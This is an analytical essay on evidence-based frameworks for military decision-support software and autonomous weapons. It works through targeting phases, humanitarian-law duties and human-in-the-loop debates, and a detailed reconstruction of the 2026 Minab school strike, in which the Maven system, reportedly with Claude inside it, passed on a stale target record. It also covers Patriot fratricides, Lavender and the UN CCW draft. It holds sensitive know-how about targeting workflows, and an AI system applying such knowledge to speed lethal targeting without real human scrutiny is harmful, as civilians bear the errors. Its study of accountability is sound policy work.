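# Evidence-based normative frameworks for battlefield decision-making technologies

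## What battlefield decision technologies are and what a framework for them does

Battlefield decision-making technologies are software and weapons that do part of finding a target, choosing what to do about it and applying force. A decision-support system gathers, sorts or recommends information for the person who makes the decision. Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human action. A normative framework for these technologies is an organised set of requirements for designing, adopting and using them, with reasons for them. It is evidence-based when each requirement rests on findings about how people and machines perform.

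Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, called for such frameworks in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), a chapter on how commanders can stay responsible for machines that act when no one can intervene. Devitt wrote that technology is rapidly changing battlefield decisions and that "evidence-based normative frameworks are needed" to guide its design, development and adoption, especially regarding the role of humans.

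Adoption has sped up since then. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 strikes on Iran, using AI tools to manage the data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, and ordered yearly reviews after that (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid update could shorten testing or leave less room for the judgement of commanders and operators. By December the Pentagon was setting deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which the secretary had proposed two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

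### Two families and a blurred border

The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, is a decision-support system. It gives users a digital map display, and every US combatant command (the regional headquarters that run operations) already uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Software of this kind can describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, forecast events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend an action such as striking a particular target. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), which compares both kinds of system for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguishes these three functions. One system may perform any or all of them.

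The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, is an autonomous weapon system. It entered service in 1980 and searches for and detects threats by itself (Sari, 2026). Weapons like this work from a target profile, a general description such as a radar signature, a shape or a speed and direction of travel. When the sensors register something that fits the profile, the weapon fires. None of this requires AI, and a landmine works on the same principle. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Militaries have mostly dealt with this by setting operating limits on place, time,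 target type, number of engagements and conditions of use. They typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a supervisor who can step in, but the ICRC sees those limits loosening.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one will attack it unless something stops it, while a decision-support system that makes the same mistake causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. That person is supposed to be the safeguard, so the distinction between the two families matters only to the extent that people catch such errors.

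The distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons can mean very little in practice. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system does, so changing a setting moves the same hardware from one category to the other. The distinction can also disappear without a change of setting. Blanchard and Bruun describe operators who passively approve whatever the software recommends, and call decision-support systems used in this way "de facto" autonomous weapons. Two causes they name are speed, which leaves less time to question an output, and automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output when other available information should have led to doubt. Their example is Habsora, an Israeli system that reportedly recommends targets in Gaza. A human formally authorises each strike, but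 little in the reported workflow slows the move from recommendation to attack.

A bill in the US House of Representatives would require guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That is a sensible model for anyone drafting a framework. Requirements based on how a unit uses a product will cover cases in which a person only confirms its output, which requirements based on the label "decision support" will miss.

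### The targeting process

The targeting process is the series of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Doctrines divide it differently. Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into four phases:

1. Commanders set the goals of the effort, for instance to stop rocket fire on a town.
2. Analysts identify possible targets, put them on a list in order of priority and look for a suitable weapon for each.
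3. Crews or operators carry out the mission. They locate the target, confirm it and attack.
4. Staff assess the result and judge whether the attack worked.

In practice the phases overlap and loop back, and many people contribute to what later looks like a single decision. Autonomous weapons act only in the third phase. Decision-support systems already have reported uses in target listing, tracking and damage assessment, though their use in setting goals is still more of an aspiration. Software that ranks targets therefore shapes what an officer sees before approving a strike, and a framework that covers only the moment of approval misses this earlier influence.

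### Legal duties and the people who hold them

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs all these attacks. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack are the feasible steps planners and commanders must take to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a less harmful weapon or calling off the strike.

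Legal review comes earlier, before a weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties to check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Autonomous weapons clearly fall under this duty, but Blanchard and Bruun point out that it is less clear whether decision-support software does.

Command responsibility, in the broad sense that Devitt uses, is a commander's legal and moral answerability for what the people and systems under their command do. Lawyers also use the term more narrowly, for a superior's liability for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. According to Devitt, moral responsibility usually requires freedom to decide, knowledge of the circumstances and the capacity to act as one intends. Investigators can check all three, at least in part, for example by finding out whether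 an officer knew what a sensor had missed.

In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC stressed that the humans using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. It added that well-designed decision support may help them reduce civilian harm.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the debate uses three labels for the human role. A person is "in the loop" when the system waits for human action before each engagement. A person is "on the loop" when the system can engage on its own but a human watches and can halt it. A person is "out of the loop" when the system selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, links the last two labels to categories in Directive 3000.09.

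Labels such as "in the loop" mark a person's position in a sequence, but they leave out the time, information, training, workload and authority that determine what the person can do in that position. An officer who gets thirty recommendations an hour, each a symbol on a map with a confidence score and an "approve" button, is in the loop. So is an officer who gets a single recommendation with the imagery behind it, a lawyer in the room and time to ask for a second look. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement to a Senate committee that "humans make decisions", reported by CNN, would be true of both.

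Supervision "on the loop" has the same gap, and tempo widens it. Tempo is how fast a system acts compared with how fast people can follow it. Devitt argues that people lose their sense of agency when tempo is very low or very high. Their attention wanes if a system does almost nothing for hours. If it constantly acts faster than they can follow, they feel powerless and may not intervene even when things are going badly, to avoid blame.

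Governments and campaigners have looked for better wording. "Meaningful human control" is the demand that humans keep enough understanding of, influence over and responsibility for a use of force. The 2025 drafts from the UN talks on autonomous weapons use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Both phrases still need an explanation of what the person must be able to do.

### What evidence can do for a norm

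Devitt does not define "evidence-based". A framework consists largely of demands that serve some further aim, and evidence can show whether people are able to meet such a demand, whether meeting it achieves the aim, and what the drawbacks are. But no experiment can establish that killing a surrendering soldier is wrong, or how much delay a commander should accept to spare one civilian.

For example, a framework might require operators to check every recommended target against a separate source before approving it. Researchers can time the check to see whether it fits into the minutes available. They can plant false recommendations and count how many the operators catch with and without the rule. They can also measure the lost time, missed targets and added danger to the operators' own side. If the check catches no errors, the requirement has failed, however reasonable it seemed. If it catches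 half the errors but takes ten minutes, the evidence narrows the choice, but someone still has to decide whether the delay is justified.

In medicine, advance care directives let patients state, while they still can, which treatments they would refuse later. Devitt uses them as the model for an advance control directive, in which a commander authorises and limits an autonomous system's actions beforehand. Yet Devitt also reports extensive evidence that the medical directives, despite some successes, have not been linked to the outcomes that matter, because decisions near the end of life change quickly and the forms rarely cover them. This evidence calls the directives into question, but not the aim of respecting patients' wishes.

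Disputes about autonomous weapons often mix the two kinds of claim. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It argues partly on legal grounds that humans must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgement. It also predicts that a weapon working from a general profile will be unable to reliably tell a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to shoulder it. Better sensors could in principle weaken the prediction, but they would not affect the legal argument. Drafters of a framework should record which kind of reason supports each demand, because otherwise it is unclear which demands new evidence ought to change.

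The opposite risk is that people treat only what they can count as evidence. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, warns that numerical considerations often overshadow humanitarian ones in targeting. One of its examples is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a set number of expected civilian casualties used in proportionality assessments. Such a figure is easy to audit, but someone must still judge whether the expected harm from a particular attack is excessive.

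### From a question to a demand

*The Integration of the Evidence-Based Framework and Military Judgment and Decision-Making* (McCullin, 2021) adapts evidence-based practice, a method that grew out of medicine, to military planning. The adapted method has six steps: ask, acquire, appraise, aggregate, apply and assess.

Asking means turning a practical worry into an answerable question. For example, "Can we trust the operators?" becomes "Do trained operators who see the raw imagery reject more false recommendations than those who see only a score?" Acquiring means searching for studies openly and by stated criteria, so that nobody can quietly leave out inconvenient ones. Appraising means judging each study's quality and relevance and dropping those that fall short. Aggregating means combining the remaining studies and looking for patterns. Applying means that the drafter uses the result to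 write a recommendation, in this example perhaps that the interface must show the imagery. Assessing means checking whether the change worked, against measures of success or failure, which usually raises the next question.

McCullin holds that a decision should reflect evidence from all four of these sources: expertise, scholarship, stakeholders and an organisation's own data. McCullin thinks scholarship is the one military planning leaves out. Stakeholders deserve equal attention here. McCullin defines them as the people a decision directly affects, which on any plain reading includes civilians near the target.

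Appraising evidence requires some way to rank different kinds of it. For battlefield decisions, a reasonable default is to prefer evidence from conditions closest to real operators using a real system under real pressure.

| Kind of evidence, strongest first | What it is good for | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operational records | What people did with a fielded system, and how often | Often secret; they log approvals better than reasons |
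| Investigations | How a particular failure unfolded, step by step | They cover only failures that someone noticed and examined |
| Experiments with officers | Whether a change in the system alters trained people's decisions | Small samples, and nobody dies |
| Experiments with the public | General human tendencies, in large samples | Participants lack military training and answer to no one |
| Simulation | How delay, sensor error and lost communications combine over many runs | Results depend on the modeller's assumptions |
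| Expert opinion | Which failures to look for when there are no data | Experts can share the same blind spots |

The default does not hold when the question is about causes. A log in which operators approve nearly every recommendation is equally consistent with an excellent machine and a passive crew. An experiment with planted errors can distinguish the two, even if its participants are students. The same experiment can reveal the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice when following it would have given a better result. Simulation is often the only way to study a system that nobody has fielded yet. Devitt describes a wargaming tool that delays messages and feeds in false sensor readings, after which simulated subordinates carry out orders that their commander did not intend. The tool had not yet been validated, so its results were a reason to examine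 communications more closely but could not support a safety claim.

Drafting a framework follows a fairly fixed order. The drafter first maps the decision and finds where it can fail, then separates the rules that already apply from those that are only proposed. The drafter next consults the findings on how people decide with machine advice, because the human role has to be one that people can perform. Once that role is specified, the drafter can address the hard case of systems that act when no one can intervene in time, and turn the requirements into design features, tests and legal review. Adoption and supervision come last, and their records are the evidence for the next revision.

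## Mapping the decision and finding where it can fail

Drafting starts with a map of the decision. The drafter draws the chain from data to effect, beginning with the oldest information that a strike depends on and ending with the assessment afterwards. The map includes every point at which a person or a program adds, ranks, checks or approves something. At each link the drafter writes down:

1. who or what acts, by post or by product name
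2. what information they act on, and where it came from
3. how much time they have
4. who could stop the process at that point, and what would give them a reason to

The second half of the last question is easy to skip. A military lawyer may have full authority to remove a target from a list but no reason to use it if they see only the record that put the target there. It also helps to note what evidence each link leaves, since investigators will have little else to work from.

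The US strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, is a good case to practise on. It took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. The targeted building had stood there for years, so a fleeting target cannot explain the error.

### What happened at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, in a building that had once belonged to the base. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike published by Just Security, describes how the school was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, when a fence was built, watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that by 2018 satellite images showed painted walls, a soccer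 pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

At least one Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school during the school day. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports that weapons specialists confirmed the missile type, which only the United States is known to operate in the conflict. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reports that by 11 March a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault. In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the building itself was the intended point of impact. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission ruled out a stray missile and collateral damage from an attack on the base.

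That is enough to treat US responsibility as established, although the US government has not accepted it. The White House rejected the UN report, and President Trump has said both that Iran did it and that nobody will ever be able to say what happened.

It is less certain whether anyone in the chain knew the building was a school. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that, according to a US official, the target's developers did not know. The UN mission found that the United States was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. Both could be true, because an officer can know that the data might be wrong without knowing that the building is a school.

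Accounts also differ on how many missiles hit the school. The UN mission counted two and Just Security three, while the Associated Press could not verify a number. The number affects the map because a pause between missiles is a link where someone might have looked again.

The casualty counts vary as well:

| Source | Number killed | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts | 157 to 168, with 157 identified by name (123 children, 34 adults) | Open sources, checked person by person |
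| UN fact-finding mission | At least 156, about 120 of them children | Interviews, imagery and munitions analysis |
| Iranian state media, in the Associated Press' account | 168, most of them children | Official announcements |
| Iranian state media, in CNN's account | 168 children and 14 adults | Official announcements |
| Letter from 25 US senators | At least 175, about 120 of them children | Press reports |

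Much of the spread comes from some outlets giving 168 as the total and others giving it as the number of children. The Airwars list supports the lower reading, and it is the most useful count for an investigator because other people can check each entry.

### The chain from record to missile

The table below applies the map to Minab. Nearly everything in it comes from unnamed officials speaking to journalists, so it is reported rather than established.

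| Link | Who or what acted | Information | Time | Who could have stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping the target record | Defense Intelligence Agency and military commands | Imagery at least seven years old | About a decade | Anyone able to correct the entry |
| Noticing the change | One analyst | Signs that the site had changed | In 2019, over six years before the strike | The analyst, if the note had reached the target database |
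| Listing and ranking | Maven and Central Command staff | The old record | Minutes | Staff with a second source |
| Review | Targeting officers and lawyers | Apparently the same record | Usually the last 24 to 48 hours | Any reviewer with a reason for doubt |
| Approval | Senior commanders | The target list, and warnings that data was old | Short, but no exact figure is public | The commanders |
| Launch | Ships' crews | Coordinates | Not public | Not public |
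| Assessment | Intelligence analysts | Imagery of the damage | About a week for the first two stages | Nobody, though a finding could have protected other sites |

The first link is a database of potential targets that the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, maintains. Each target has a "basic encyclopedia" number. Military agencies and commands are responsible for keeping the intelligence behind each number current, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites a Los Angeles Times investigation.

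In 2019 an analyst noted in a digital intelligence tool that the site had changed, but the tool was not connected to the database that officers use to develop targets. Other staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the entry, according to the senators' letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the authoritative one, according to The Decoder. So the US military as an institution had the correct information, or at least a strong hint of it, for more than six years.

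Until July, the public account was that officers had no reason to suspect their data. CNN then reported that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) cites two sources who said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that staff under pressure from the Pentagon first updated the targets that posed the most direct threat, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries still contained old information when the war began, some of it ten years old.

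If CNN's sources are right, the commanders knew the data was old but didn't know this building was a school. A warning about a whole class of entries doesn't show a commander which one is wrong.

Several checks came between the database record and the launch. Just Security places the likely failure in target development, when US doctrine requires officers to confirm that a target is lawful and its data current. They are supposed to consult all available intelligence rather than simply accept the database entry. A military lawyer also reviews the target, but a review based on the old classification would not have exposed the mistake.

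The military also keeps no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. A former official told the Associated Press that people in the Pentagon knew those lists were out of date, and that work on updating them had stopped. Target vetting, a procedure that tests the intelligence behind a target, is optional. It is unclear whether Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used it before the strike.

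The order of the checks was another weakness. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers usually look over targets in the last day or two and, if they notice an anomaly, send the target for computer analysis that compares old and new images. The tool best suited to finding a change therefore ran only if a person already suspected one. Reviewers who had the old record but no recent image had little reason to suspect a change.

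### Maven's part in the campaign

In Iran, the Maven Smart System combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications, and displayed data on a map. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed how to attack it and with what weapon. The system included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Using the two together, commanders could generate target lists by type, rank them by importance and produce new lists from damage reports within minutes, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

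US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day and over 13,000 by the 38th, by the White House's count. That is one target every 86 seconds on the first day and an average of about 340 a day over the 38 days. These rates don't show how long anyone spent on a given target, because many people work in parallel and planners had prepared many targets before the war. The Decoder reports that Maven, with Claude inside it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That is close to the number struck, but none of these reports gives the share of struck targets that the software had recommended.

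In March, officials told the New York Times that the error was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology" and called it human error, as Klare relates. Albergotti, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, reported that the compound was probably on a target list that people had built up over decades, and that they had missed the school. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan, one that hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and another that killed 10 civilians in 2021. US forces also bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because of an outdated map, so the military can clearly make this kind of mistake without Maven.

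In September, officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review gave Bloomberg a different account, in which overreliance on Maven was one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated imagery. According to Torpey's summary of their description, staff fed the Minab record into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected the software to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is not clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

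These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The March statements address who made the error, and the September account addresses why nobody caught it. Every account agrees that people made the error years earlier. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that AI can amplify existing failures without having created the faulty intelligence. The best reading of the public evidence is that Maven quickly passed on a record that already misidentified a school as a base, and that some of the people who received it believed Maven had checked it. The evidence for that belief comes from anonymous officials who may have their own reasons for blaming a product, and only the full report could confirm it.

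### The investigation

The Pentagon has not published that report. An officer from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted findings in April. On 19 May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in October advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff the report would stay closed until at least the midterm elections on 3 November. On 20 October Hegseth told a reporter that the investigation was still going on and that the Pentagon would release it "when it's time", according to Rupar's (2026) transcript.

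A second gap in the record is the unfinished battle damage assessment. Analysts normally carry out this assessment in three stages after a notable strike. In the first two, they check whether the weapon hit the target and damaged it. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reports that staff finished the first two stages within a week of the Minab strike, but that nobody had ordered the third as of early July. One US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace it, but CNN's sources disagreed, saying both could have gone ahead together.

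The same sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews. Other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran at the time, presumably from the same databases. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after a US missile killed 10 civilians in Kabul in 2021.

### Two earlier cases

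During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not see the wider picture of air traffic. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

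The second was a US Navy F/A-18, on 2 April. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018), his book on autonomous weapons. Patriot operators saw a false track that looked like an incoming ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending to prepare them. The system was in auto-fire mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, without anyone deciding to shoot at that moment.

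In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot system had operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. That approach would make sense under a heavy missile attack. In Iraq there were few enemy missiles and tens of thousands of friendly flights, so even a low misclassification rate was likely to kill someone.

The other case is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, whereas Habsora recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Yuval Abraham described Lavender in +972 Magazine in April 2024, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked up to 37,000 people, and that a check of a few hundred cases had found it right about 90 percent of the time. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly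 to confirm that the person was a man.

The Israeli military denied this account, saying it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently.

The dispute remains open because neither side has published logs. A log of how long officers spent on each target and how many targets they rejected would settle much of it. If the reported figures are right, one in ten of the people marked was not a militant, and checking each person's sex would have caught only the women wrongly marked as men.

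### Five types of failure

The cases show five ways a chain can fail. Each needs a different remedy, and requiring a human to approve every strike addresses very few of them.

| Failure | Where it appeared | Would a human approval rule have caught it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stale data | Minab: the entry still described a base | No. People approved the target |
| Checks that rely on the same source | Minab: ranking and legal review apparently used one record | No. The rule adds one more reader of that record |
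| Too little time | The Tornado; reportedly Minab and Lavender | No, unless the rule also protects time for the check |
| Unclear authority | The F/A-18; reportedly Minab | For the F/A-18, probably. For Minab, no |
| No record | Minab and Lavender | No. An approval shows that someone agreed, not why |

The F/A-18 case is the only one that clearly supports the rule. If the system had required a separate human command to fire, the order to get ready would not have launched a missile. Even then, the operators believed that they were facing a missile, so they might well have given the command a few seconds later. In the Tornado case, the crew did choose to fire, so requiring a human command would not have helped.

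Stale data and shared sources are easy to confuse because they occurred together at Minab. Stale data is a fault in one record, and updating the record fixes it. When checks share a source, the fault is in how the checks are arranged, so a new error would get through as easily as an old one. Suppose three reviewers working from separate evidence would each catch half of all wrong targets. Only one error in eight would get past all three. If they all read the same faulty entry, and nothing in it looks odd, every such error gets past them. A drafter can find this weakness on the map by tracing each check back to its source and counting the separate sources.

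Time is harder to judge from outside. The reported 20 seconds and the Tornado crew's minute are figures for a single decision, while the Minab reports give no figure and describe only pressure and compressed review. A Patriot crew that believes a missile is on its way must decide before it arrives, but the Minab compound was a fixed target, and its deadline came from the plan for the opening assault. Commanders could have left low-priority fixed targets for the second day. The section on specifying the human role discusses how much time a reviewer needs.

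Authority at Minab was unclear, though less obviously so than in the F/A-18 case. The Defense Intelligence Agency kept the database, but according to Just Security, targeting officers, lawyers and the approving commander all shared the duty to verify. Some users thought Maven did part of this verification, but Palantir says it did not. Each person could therefore reasonably assume that someone else had done the work. Mapping the decision exposes this problem because the drafter cannot write a single name beside "confirms that the data is current".

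The last type, no record, includes missing logs and also records that people can't find when they need them, such as the analyst's 2019 remarks. It is still not public whether anyone requested target vetting or the computer comparison of images, and the third stage of the damage assessment had not begun by July. Only the first of these gaps was a cause of the strike, but all of them make it harder to stop the next one.

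### Could AI have caught the error?

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake and could have prevented it. A closer comparison of satellite images or an internet search would have revealed the school, which even appeared in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts want automatic checks of target lists against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any anomaly. Palantir has since added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. They have reportedly caught some anomalies already, according to Torpey.

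This is convincing as a claim about detection, because the evidence was public, plentiful and years old. Older Pentagon figures are less encouraging, but they measure how well software recognises objects in images, which is much harder than looking up an address in a public map. In that data, published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and under 30 percent of the time in bad conditions.

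The extra work also looks manageable. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets has ten wrong records, and an automatic check flags eight of them along with one in twenty of the correct records. Reviewers would get about 58 flags. At 20 minutes each, these would take about 19 hours to review, or about two hours for ten analysts. These numbers are invented, but the real ones would have to be far worse to make the check impractical. The check would also cover the low-priority targets that Central Command staff reportedly had no time to update.

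It is less certain that a flag would have stopped the missile. An analyst had already noticed the change, but the remark led to no action. Commanders also reportedly bypassed warnings already in the databases, and they could have ignored a machine's flag too. A message reading "this building appears on public maps as a school" is probably much harder to dismiss than a general notice that Iranian data is old, but that is a guess about how commanders behave under pressure. An exercise with planted errors could test it by counting how many flagged targets commanders hold back.

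An automatic check also creates a risk. It will miss some sites, such as a school that opened last year and has no website, and reviewers will look less carefully at those sites if they take the absence of a flag as proof that someone has checked. Some Maven users reportedly made that assumption before the software had any such feature, and they would have more reason to make it once the feature worked most of the time. The check should therefore run on every target and draw on sources other than the target database. Its flags should appear in the record the commander sees, and a flagged target should stay on hold until a named person clears it. When the check finds nothing, the display should list the sources it searched and their dates, so that nobody mistakes an empty result for a verified target.

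## Sorting out which rules already apply

Once the drafter has mapped where a decision can fail, they need to know whether a rule already covers that point. A rule already covered the failure at Minab. Additional Protocol I requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. The United States has not joined the protocol, but most lawyers regard the duty as customary law, which binds the country anyway. A new rule telling staff to verify targets would therefore have added nothing, but a rule on how recent the imagery must be and who must look at it might have helped.

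Existing demands fall into four groups:

1. Binding law. Treaties bind the states that join them. Custom, meaning general practice that states accept as law, binds nearly everyone. A breach can lead to claims against the state or to the prosecution of individuals.
2. Agreed but non-binding text. Governments have signed or adopted it without taking on a legal duty, so ignoring it costs them reputation at most.
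3. National policy. It works like an order inside one ministry or armed force, and whoever issued it can usually waive or rewrite it.
4. Contested proposals. Some governments or organisations want these rules and others reject them.

One document can mix all of these, so it is safer to sort sentence by sentence. For example, a UN transcript records Türkiye's delegation speaking on 4 September 2026, hours before a UN expert group adopted a report on autonomous weapons. The delegation said that "must" in the report only reflects duties that each state already has. On that reading, a "must" in a non-binding report binds a state only as far as existing law already does.

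The same demand can also belong to different groups in different states. Legal review of new weapons is a treaty duty for Britain and Australia, which have joined Additional Protocol I. Türkiye and the United States have not joined, and the US military reviews its weapons under its own policy. The drafter should therefore specify the state when recording each demand's status.

### Making a demand testable

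Official texts often use words such as "appropriate", "adequately" and "timely" without defining what would satisfy them, which is the difficult part. To turn such a demand into a requirement, the drafter specifies who does what, under which conditions and how well, and what result would show failure.

The demand that operators be able to deactivate a weapon in a timely manner can be tested. If a drone takes 40 seconds from selecting a target to hitting it, "timely" means that the operator notices a mistake, decides to stop the attack and gets the command through in less than 40 seconds. Testers can stage 50 attacks on wrong targets without warning the crews. If the crews stop only 20, the weapon fails the requirement, even if its abort button works.

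The table does the same for one demand from each group. The thresholds are placeholders.

| Demand | Status | Testable version | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verify that the target is military | Binding law | Staff check each fixed target against imagery less than 30 days old, from outside the target database | In an exercise, staff pass outdated records that testers have planted |
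| Limit the area and duration of use | Agreed, non-binding (UN report, 2026) | In trials with jamming, the weapon attacks nothing outside the set area and period | Any attack outside them |
| Give operators an interface they readily understand | National policy (US) | Trained operators correctly predict the system's next action in 95 of 100 scenarios | A lower score, or one that collapses when operators are busy |
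| Ban autonomous weapons that target people | Contested | The prediction behind it: such weapons cannot tell surrendering soldiers from fighting ones | In realistic trials, a weapon does this as well as trained soldiers |

Trial results have different consequences for each group. If staff cannot verify targets in the time available, the legal duty to do so remains, and commanders have to slow down or stop using the system that way. If a policy achieves nothing, the ministry can change it. Good trial results would not affect the ICRC's legal argument for the proposed ban.

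### The UN draft of December 2025

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, for example, had 111 parties in May 2026.

In 2023 the parties asked a group of governmental experts to formulate "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons by consensus, so any state can block the result. The group met for 30 days over three years. From 2024 it worked on a draft that the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised between sessions.

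By September 2025, 42 states considered the draft ready for negotiation. Britain was not among them, the campaign organization Article 36 reported in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. That November, a working paper published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2025) called the draft a sufficient basis for completing the group's task.

The version of 18 December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. It prohibits using them when their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It also describes context-appropriate human judgement and control as necessary for complying with international law, and lists five measures by which states should ensure it:

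1. A responsible chain of command operates the weapon. A human assesses the legal obligations, particularly the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets, and gives due regard to ethics.
2. The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects. They do this partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
3. The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
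4. Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or it has a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it.
5. The weapon operates only within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

The limits in the second measure are the easiest to test, because a planner can set a figure or list for each one and testers can check whether the weapon stays within it. "Adequately" is harder to test, but one way is to ask commanders before a trial what they expect the weapon to hit, then compare their answers with what it hits.

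The other measures have gaps that a drafter should close. The word "significantly" in the third could allow a system to extend its search by a small amount many times. The fourth offers alternatives, so a weapon that nobody can recall would satisfy it if it destroyed itself after an hour. Read literally, the fifth would rule out attacks on people, since people are not objects. But states only "should" follow it, and Human Rights Watch was still asking for a ban on targeting people nine months later.

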